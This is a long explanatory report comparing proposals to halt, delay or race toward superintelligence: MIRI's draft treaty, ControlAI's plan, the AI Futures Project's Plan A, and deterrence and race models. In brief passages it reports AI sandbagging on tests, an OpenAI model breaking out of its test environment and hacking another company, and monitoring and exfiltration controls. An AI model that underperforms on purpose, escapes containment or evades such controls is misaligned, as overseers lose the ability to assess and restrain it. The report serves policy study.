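A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but do not include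 them in the draft.

### How a halt might end

The treaty has no expiry date. In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project instead of a renewed race.

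The first condition is hard to meet during a halt because researchers could test their methods on existing models, but not on the more capable ones the methods are meant for. Somebody would eventually have to build a stronger system without complete evidence that it was safe. A single cautious project could do this in small steps, and that is a better reason for a halt than the hope of being certain about safety beforehand.

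A common worry is that AI development would surge once a halt ended. If the stock of chips for running models kept growing at its early-2025 pace through a five-year halt, the world would end up with almost 100 times as many, and developers could immediately use them for enormous training runs. The draft addresses this by letting the United States and China cap chip production and by restricting research on better chips.

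Those measures would help less if the halt collapsed than if it ended by agreement, because countries would still have their chips and know that their rivals did too. Dismantling the chips and the factories might make a rush to superintelligence take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of current AI. They concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

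Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer if necessary. They disagree with researchers who think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may already be too dangerous to use.

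### Concentrated power, lost benefits and the odds of extinction

The treaty would concentrate power in two governments, one of them authoritarian, and give both a reason to watch researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

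Their comparison is persuasive if the only alternative is a race that somebody wins, but less so against Forethought's proposals, which try to spread control over AI without halting its development. The treaty would also leave existing models legal, and a government could use them for surveillance during the halt. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium, the same as for light-touch regulation.

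Scher and colleagues also admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars. The largest loss would be any benefits a safe superintelligence could have brought.

A rough calculation shows how large that loss could be. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. Suppose, at the extreme, that aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. If we count only people alive today, a ten-year halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay would lose, and a 30-year halt by more than 22 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% would reject the longer halt on this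 basis, while MIRI, which considers extinction the likely outcome, would easily accept it. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger, because extinction would prevent them from living.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The question about loss of control that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite produced a higher figure, so the estimates depend on the wording. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance should be enough to justify strict precautions, because the nuclear industry takes them against far smaller risks.

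That comparison supports strong precautions but doesn't show that a decades-long halt is the right one. A halt could itself lead to war or dictatorship, so governments need to know how much it would lower the total risk and whether a less drastic measure would lower it nearly as much, but nobody has good estimates of either.

The early steps require less agreement about the odds of extinction. *A Narrow Path* and AI 2040 lay out phased plans, and Scher and colleagues likewise sketch a possible sequence. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals. They would later set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. A government that thought extinction very unlikely could still want all of these steps, if only to avoid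 mistaking a rival's new model for preparations for an attack.

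## Phased plans to prohibit or delay superintelligence

Phased plans begin with measures that many governments might accept and attach conditions to each later step. For example, a government can agree to announce its large training runs without deciding whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Two of the most detailed plans come from the campaign group ControlAI and from the AI Futures Project, which disagree about the purpose of a delay. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence for at least 20 years while researchers develop a science of intelligence. The AI Futures Project wants AI to keep improving under supervision until it can help solve alignment.

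### The three phases of A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Its staff assumed that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asked how to prevent this for at least 20 years without one country imposing its will on the rest.

| | Phase 0: Safety | Phase 1: Stability | Phase 2: Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop anyone from building superintelligence | Keep the ban from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers | Develop transformative AI that stays under human control |
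| Duration | 20 years of protection | No set length | No set length |
| Main rules | Bans on superintelligence and on AI that can hack or do AI research; licences for advanced AI | Common limits that countries enforce together | AI that engineers make safe by design |
| Institutions | National regulators | An international oversight system | Research on how to measure and predict intelligence |
| Condition for moving on | Enough countries have passed laws to support a treaty | The ban holds and the international system is stable | |

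In the first phase, ControlAI would prohibit automated AI research, which drives the software loop, as well as superintelligence itself. The introduction to *A Narrow Path* acknowledges that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before building it. If only superintelligence were banned, the ban would already have failed by the time a test showed that a system was superintelligent.

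Readers asked what the plan's prohibition on "AIs improving other AIs" would cover. A model that designs better training methods clearly falls under it, but a simple program that removes duplicate pages from training data also improves other AI slightly. A broad definition would outlaw the coding tools that Anthropic's engineers already use every day, and a narrow one might let companies automate research one task at a time.

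ControlAI expects the first phase to work for 20 years if governments carry it out correctly, though this is more a design target than a finding. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a given amount of computing power would become about 3.5 billion times as effective over 20 years. Even if efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would become more than 3,000 times as effective. The plan also relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians, which is hard to imagine in a one-party state such as China.

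The condition for leaving the last phase is vague. A mature science of intelligence would presumably let engineers predict what a system can do before they train it, but ControlAI's summary of the plan includes no test for whether the science is mature enough.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a comparable proposal, without a timetable, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would let companies build systems that lack at least one of the three. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could, for instance, prove their systems safe. Companies could profit from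 the permitted systems during the delay, which may make them more willing to accept it.

### From plan to lobbying

ControlAI has turned its plan into a two-step campaign. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it asks supporters to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then brief every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists. Anyone can join without ControlAI's permission. ControlAI has written policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States. It expects national laws to come first and build pressure for a treaty.

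ControlAI tested the approach on British legislators after it published *A Narrow Path*. In less than three months, more than 20 members of the two houses of Parliament publicly supported the campaign. They were over a third of those it had briefed, which implies roughly 60 briefings in a Parliament of about 1,400 members. The rate is impressive for such an unfamiliar subject, though legislators who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse one. The supporters also endorsed less than the plan proposes. They recognised a risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which a legislator can do while opposing a 20-year ban.

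By 2026 the campaign was openly asking for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. That same month, AI laboratories proposed pacing development, which would stop well short of prohibition. The British pilot shows that direct briefings can win statements of concern, but not that they can win votes for a law that would cost an industry billions.

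### The stages of Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2040 in July 2026, and calls the strategy in it Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation. In it, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *Introducing Plan A* describes the main stages:

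| Period | What governments do | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race, find each other's chips and put them under joint inspection | Each side is confident that the other cannot cheat or steal models |
| Early 2030s | They let companies train stronger AI, under a shared limit on capability that rises over time | AI reaches the level of the best human experts |
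| Mid-2030s | They pause, and use this AI for alignment research and other problems | They are very certain that the AI is aligned |
| About 2040 | They give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons | The AI advises that superintelligence is safe to build |

The plan rests on the AI Futures Project's view that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, that no company will have much of a lead, and that none will slow down alone. The plan also assumes that China will want a deal because it is losing the race. In the mid-2030s stage, people would have to control AI as clever as the best human experts, even if it is not fully aligned. Other AI systems and human monitors would watch everything it did. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades.

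### Why the delay ends around 2040

MIRI wants a halt that can last as long as alignment takes. The AI Futures Project thinks that waiting too long is also dangerous, partly because the agreement may not last. New START and its predecessor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran soon broke down. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening at all, and that the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant from year to year, it would be about 6.3% annually, and the agreement would have a 27% chance of surviving intact for 20 years and a 4% chance of surviving for 50.

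Hidden chips set another limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the power consumption of large data centres. A government might use the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year with all of a country's chips would take about 26 years with 1.5% of them, or between 10 and 44 years across the interval. This fits the AI Futures Project's conclusion that a secret project would need more than a decade. The calculation assumes that the project cannot start from a stolen, more advanced model.

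Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the limits over time, as they would under MIRI's treaty. Preventing that indefinitely could require very intrusive controls on research and the economy. *Introducing Plan A* adds that a longer delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent.

### Public research, many companies and the threat of destruction

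Under Plan A, companies would have to publish all their research on how to make AI better. Regulators and outside scientists could then spot a dangerous method before anyone used it at scale, and a government would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal as learning what is scary and then not doing it. Publication would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no small group would control the only superintelligence. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams usually increased the danger, but a shared limit on capability would remove most of the reward for neglecting safety.

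The obvious danger to such a plan is that somebody publishes an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. In an online debate with the AI Futures Project, one reader wanted to restrict advanced work to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the secret and could each run superintelligence without the other noticing. One of the scenario's authors said that restricting discussion among researchers would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if they had political support. The plan already lets governments ban the use of particular algorithms. The dispute depends on whether most important discoveries work only with huge amounts of computing power. If they do, a secret project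 gains little from reading about them.

To discourage cheating, each side would be able to destroy the other's newest computers. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them encrypted permission. A country that broke the agreement would lose the chips it needed to benefit from cheating. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

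### What happens if the agreement collapses

Plan A slows software progress but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares these chips to dry wood piled beside a fire. The AI Futures Project's modelling implies that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the plan collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times faster, and one that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and could be over in less than a day. Companies could also immediately start using algorithms that had been published but forbidden.

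The plan's defence against secret projects and its weakness after a collapse both follow from the estimate of how much computing power matters. If it matters greatly, a secret project with few chips is harmless, but a large stock of idle chips is very dangerous after a collapse.

Whether this counts against the plan depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the agreement has a 48% chance of failing, and the risk of AI takeover is 2% if it holds and 50% if it fails. The total risk is then 0.52 × 2% + 0.48 × 50%, or about 25%. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk without the plan at 10% should reject it. Kokotajlo, who thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions, should accept it. Davidson reasons the same way and remains broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

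Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would keep the chips safe. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating country could defend its data centres or copy its best models elsewhere. Above all, its rival might decide not to strike. In the scenario for 2040, China has more than half as many chips as the United States, but if both sides destroyed everything within reach and had only their reserves left, it would have only a tenth as many. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

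A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that radar can show missiles in the air, but the sign of an intelligence explosion might be that a panel of experts who usually disagree agrees that one is under way. Davidson suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes. This would remove the hesitation but also the last human check on a false alarm. It would also require trustworthy AI before the plan has finished producing it.

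Davidson leans towards the reverse approach, at least at first. Governments would stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, they could add chips later, whereas it would be very hard to destroy valuable data centres once built. The drawbacks are that secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and that the most efficient models may reason in a form people cannot read. Larsen accepts that limiting chips deserves a detailed scenario of its own.

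### Who would decide, and who would be watching

The same critic argues that Plan A is incomplete because it explains how governments could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout at and threaten each other until China gives way. A trade agreement would normally provide a tribunal for such disputes, and a government would want one before giving a rival the power to damage its economy. A scenario co-author replied that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present race, and invited others to propose a better system. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign.

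China might also not want the deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Friedman sees a harder problem: Beijing would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse to give China either. Davidson also worries that if the agreement collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today.

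Inspectors who can see what every data centre is doing can also see what people ask their AI. According to the critic, Plan A would guarantee full privacy for only 100,000 chips' worth of consumer use, even once the total stock has grown to 100 billion chips. That is one chip in a million, in an economy that runs almost entirely on AI. An author replied that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that the alternatives would be worse because fewer companies and countries would control the technology.

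### The research governments would need first

Both plans would require governments to write laws about things that nobody can yet measure well.

| What a government needs | What researchers have worked out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions that a court can enforce | Limits on computing power; Aguirre's three-part definition of AGI | A boundary for AI that improves AI |
| Tests for banned capabilities | Tests that can show a model has a dangerous skill | Good evidence that a model lacks the skill |
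| Verification | Designs for inspecting data centres; estimates of hidden chips | Equipment that works at full scale |
| Treaty design | Draft articles from MIRI; one detailed scenario | Voting rules, and reasons for other countries to join |
| Criteria for resuming development | Lists of possible conditions | A measurable threshold, and an authority to apply it |

Terms become harder to define as a plan gets more ambitious. Larsen admits that robots, unlike chips, have no natural unit of performance, so nobody knows how to write the limit on robots that Plan A needs. The plan would also restrict how persuasive AI can be, which requires a legal distinction between helping people learn and convincing them that you are right.

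One successful test proves that a model can do something, but failed tests are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails to break into a computer in 300 independent attempts, a regulator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million attempts would still produce about 10,000 break-ins. A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry in a contest to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, raises this problem.

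ControlAI's draft rules would require companies, before running a model, to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities. No existing test can show this for a very capable model. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed system evaluations and assessment of loss-of-control risk as research priorities. Testing can also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an incident in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company to look for the answers.

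Researchers have studied verification in the most detail, but Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario has a worldwide system running within about three years. Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that much better analysis is possible. He wants someone to study three answerable questions that the plan depends on: how often comparable agreements have collapsed, how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal, and whether limiting large experiments slows software progress.

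The criteria for resuming development are mostly asserted without supporting argument. Larsen lists possible conditions for ending an indefinite halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S: progress in alignment, lie detectors for AI, digital copies of human minds, and enhanced human intelligence. These would take very different lengths of time to meet. One of the scenario's authors thought that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 years. Plan A requires governments to be very certain that AI is aligned, but a Chinese and an American regulator could look at the same evidence and disagree. They would need to agree on the required evidence before the pause, while neither knew whose companies would benefit from ending it.

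### When the researchers are also campaigners

ControlAI decided that governments should prohibit superintelligence and then worked out how they could do it. Researchers conducting an open inquiry would also ask whether a five-year delay, or better security at AI companies, might reduce the risk as much with fewer drawbacks, and they would have to be willing to publish their findings if the answer was yes. A fixed conclusion also affects which results reach the public. ControlAI reports that a third of briefed legislators gave their support, but a researcher would learn at least as much from why the other two-thirds did not.

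ControlAI answers that the need for action is already clear. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction for years, but ControlAI thinks they combined those warnings with fatalism and inaction. It says it is only asking governments to apply the standards they already use for other high-risk industries. This is a fair defence of campaigning, and people who see an emergency can't reasonably be expected to study it neutrally. But the defence doesn't make the 20-year estimate any more reliable. Legislators should treat ControlAI's draft bills as one side's proposals and have someone else test them.

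The AI Futures Project has a different answer, scenario scrutiny. It argues that trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy proposal succeeds would expose serious problems in most proposals, and that advocates avoid the exercise for this reason. It therefore wrote such a story for its own plan, and asks critics to compare the result with other real plans instead of "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". The exercise has made the plan much easier to criticise. For example, Davidson could calculate the effect of a collapse only because the scenario specifies how many chips exist in each year.

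However, Larsen and his co-authors choose what happens in their own test. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. A tougher test would let critics play China, Congress and the chip companies, and would count how often the deal survived. Larsen has asked for detailed scenarios of rival plans and is considering prizes for follow-up research, and one of his co-authors says that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. This openness makes the project more like ordinary research than ControlAI's campaign is, though Larsen and his co-authors still decide which criticisms to accept.

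A fixed goal can also leave its supporters unprepared for failure. Alexander (2026), who helped write parts of the AI 2040 scenario and has recommended grants for verification technology, supports a global pause. In *Against SURA*, he objects to a strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness with no plan for what to do if the race continues. His fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to keep their lead, for example two months, and use that time to work on alignment at the last moment, when their AI can help most. This requires strong alignment teams inside the leading companies, so persuading safety-minded employees to quit could weaken the fallback without making a treaty any more likely.

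## National superintelligence projects and the charge that they fuel an arms race

Alexander's fallback depends on a careful company holding a lead of about two months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the American government would and should hold the lead instead. His essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted a state project to build superintelligence, and five months later an official commission asked Congress to start one. Critics reply that such a project could start the arms race its supporters want to win. Some make the same complaint about research on decisive leads in general, since governments may act on it.

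### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

In the essay *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will make the entire American arsenal obsolete within years, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. He thinks that once officials understood this, they would not leave the technology to a start-up, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one. He predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

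Aschenbrenner expected the US government to notice late and then act all at once, as it did with COVID in March 2020. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi then received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Since Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable, he wants it to start early, while officials still have a couple of years to learn the subject and secure the laboratories.

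The government could work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without nationalising anything. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He thinks companies cannot do this alone, partly because a start-up cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing its models a top priority, and would lose its lead if a model were stolen. He also argues that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas constitutions, courts and military tradition have long restrained governments with powerful weapons. Competing companies would find it hard to stop for three months when a safety test looked worrying, but a merged project could use part of its lead to do so. Finally, a government could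 offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise not to attack them, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on a fast takeoff. He accepts that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, but rejects it for an intelligence explosion because he expects the situation to change every week and life-or-death decisions to be based on ambiguous data. Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected in *Lawfare* that the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's short timelines needed more scrutiny.

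His point about the chain of command is less reassuring than it seems. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes most Americans uncomfortable. A superintelligence project run on the same principle would shift the danger from a company's chief executive to a president. nonplus estimates that heads of government account for most of the risk of extreme power concentration.

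In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question what would happen after an American victory. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack before the project was finished, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall et al. see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has said it wants "global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner himself was not confident that the government would run such a project competently.

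### What Washington has done

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give the programme national priority.

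Officials soon adopted the comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that uses AI to speed up science. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 of the mission's projects in July 2026.

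The Genesis Mission resembles a large grant scheme more than the project Aschenbrenner described. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that universities lead about 60% of the projects and companies fewer than 7%. Their subjects include nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that share would be about $120 billion, or 24 times the money committed to Genesis.

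The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." But the site uses the term for almost everything to do with AI, including lessons for schoolchildren and a student competition, so the slogan is poor evidence that the government is building AI far beyond human ability.

The US government has shown that it can intervene in private AI projects. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with new safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier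 that year had already made the public aware that a government might decide a lab was too important to leave in private hands.

Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared the essay series with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the series' forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of its political forecasts were off track. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports. So the United States has no Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner may still prove right, since his dates run to 2028, and the Commerce Department's action suggests that the government could take control quickly if it wanted to.

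### One Western project or several

If the government did take control, it would have to decide whether to merge the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* noted that people were discussing a central project with little analysis of whether it was a good idea. It compares one project with several by their effects on racing, security and the concentration of power:

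| | How one project could help | How it could do harm | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Western companies stop competing with each other | China speeds up in response | How strongly China reacts, and how much harder theft becomes |
| Security | More money and fewer systems to protect | Larger and earlier attacks | How secure several projects could be with government help |
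| Concentrated power | The project could have checks and balances built in | No rival Western project, less access for everyone else, and closer integration with the American government | How well those checks would work, and how concentrated power would be with several projects |

A national project could either ease or worsen racing. Armstrong and colleagues model a race between AI teams. When skill (µ) is 2 and each team knows only its own capability, merging five teams into two cuts the chance of disaster from 44% to 19% if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 33% if the merger doubles enmity.

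Centralising AI development would not necessarily make it more secure, because a large project may have as many vulnerable components as several small ones. Governments could also provide companies with guards, vetting and intelligence without merging them. Both points weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone makes a government project necessary.

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising development in a single project would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, and recommends that researchers work on improving whichever arrangement governments choose, rather than on promoting a single project.

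Readers objected that this guess assumes a low chance of AI takeover. If misaligned AI is the main danger, fewer projects mean fewer chances to build it. If each project had an independent 10% chance of producing AI that takes over, five projects would carry a 41% risk, compared with 10% for one. But companies use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and if the first project to reach superintelligence can stop the others, the total risk is only that project's 10%. The safety argument for merging projects is therefore strongest when several would otherwise reach superintelligence.

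How much the choice matters also depends on takeoff speed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would decide what happens next, including whether to share its power. Forethought has since studied international projects, including one modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. That project would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

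### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Any single project, national or international, would be an obvious target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this vulnerability could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states have reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, because a developer that loses control of its AI endangers every country and one that keeps control can dominate the others. A threatened state would therefore try to wreck the project, secretly at first and by attacking data centres if necessary. Each government can foresee this, so none makes a bid. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes relations between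 the leading AI powers.

Besides deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to compete economically, for example by making more chips at home. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into data centres and build those centres far from cities.

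Under MAIM, both sides slow down without having to trust each other or sign anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accepts that such a regime would prevent a race but warns that it relies on threats of military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects from hacking and other covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher likewise rate the risk of war as high in their sabotage scenario.

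Whether a government would carry out the threat depends on how sure it is about the rival project. Let q be the chance that the project will bring domination, L the harm of being dominated, w the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war, and N the harm of that war. Assuming that sabotage works, a government gains from it if

q × L > w × N

If domination would be half as bad as nuclear war and the government gives the project a 5% chance of success, sabotage makes sense only if the chance of war is below 2.5%. If the government gives the project an 80% chance, it can accept a chance of war of up to 40%. Rendall and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but think war is much more likely if an intelligence explosion is visibly under way. The threat is therefore most credible at the end, when there may be only days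 left to carry it out.

Companies in both countries have kept training stronger models since March 2025, so any threat of sabotage has not stopped them. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that the threat applies only to a bid for dominance, not to ordinary progress. Governments would then have to agree on where ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors list setting these thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clear criteria for success.

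### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw a different conclusion from the same fear of domination. They accept two assumptions made by those who want to race and argue that these make racing a mistake. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about survival.

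On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because a project of this size needs conspicuous data centres, chips and electricity.
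- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Good security doesn't solve the problem. It would keep China from stealing the project's results and easily keeping pace, but it would also give China a stronger reason to attack. A single secure site would be an easier target than many scattered ones.

The same assumptions make it more likely that the winner would lose control of its AI. An advantage over every other army and every other advanced AI would probably require an extremely rapid jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A rapid jump would leave less time to develop methods of control, and racing diverts money and staff from that work. Even if the project kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own country and could stage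 a coup, even if the race was meant to defend democracy.

### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of a race often reply that it is bad but unavoidable. If each side gains by racing whatever the other does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and promises of restraint are worthless. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back too. They illustrate this with the following payoffs for each state:

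| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be a state's confidence that its rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

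But the conclusion is sensitive to the numbers they chose. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, a state would race even if it fully trusted its rival, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

Another example in the paper favors racing. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. Inspections would change its mind only if they cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, or below 2% for a government that put the risk of losing control at 2%. The two examples differ because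 racing alone is nearly worthless in the first but halves the danger in the second. A government that expects to keep control of its AI will find the second more realistic.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model more generally how states' beliefs determine whether they race. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make superintelligence safe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, even if they expect the race to end badly. Between these two cases, they face a trust dilemma, in which each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

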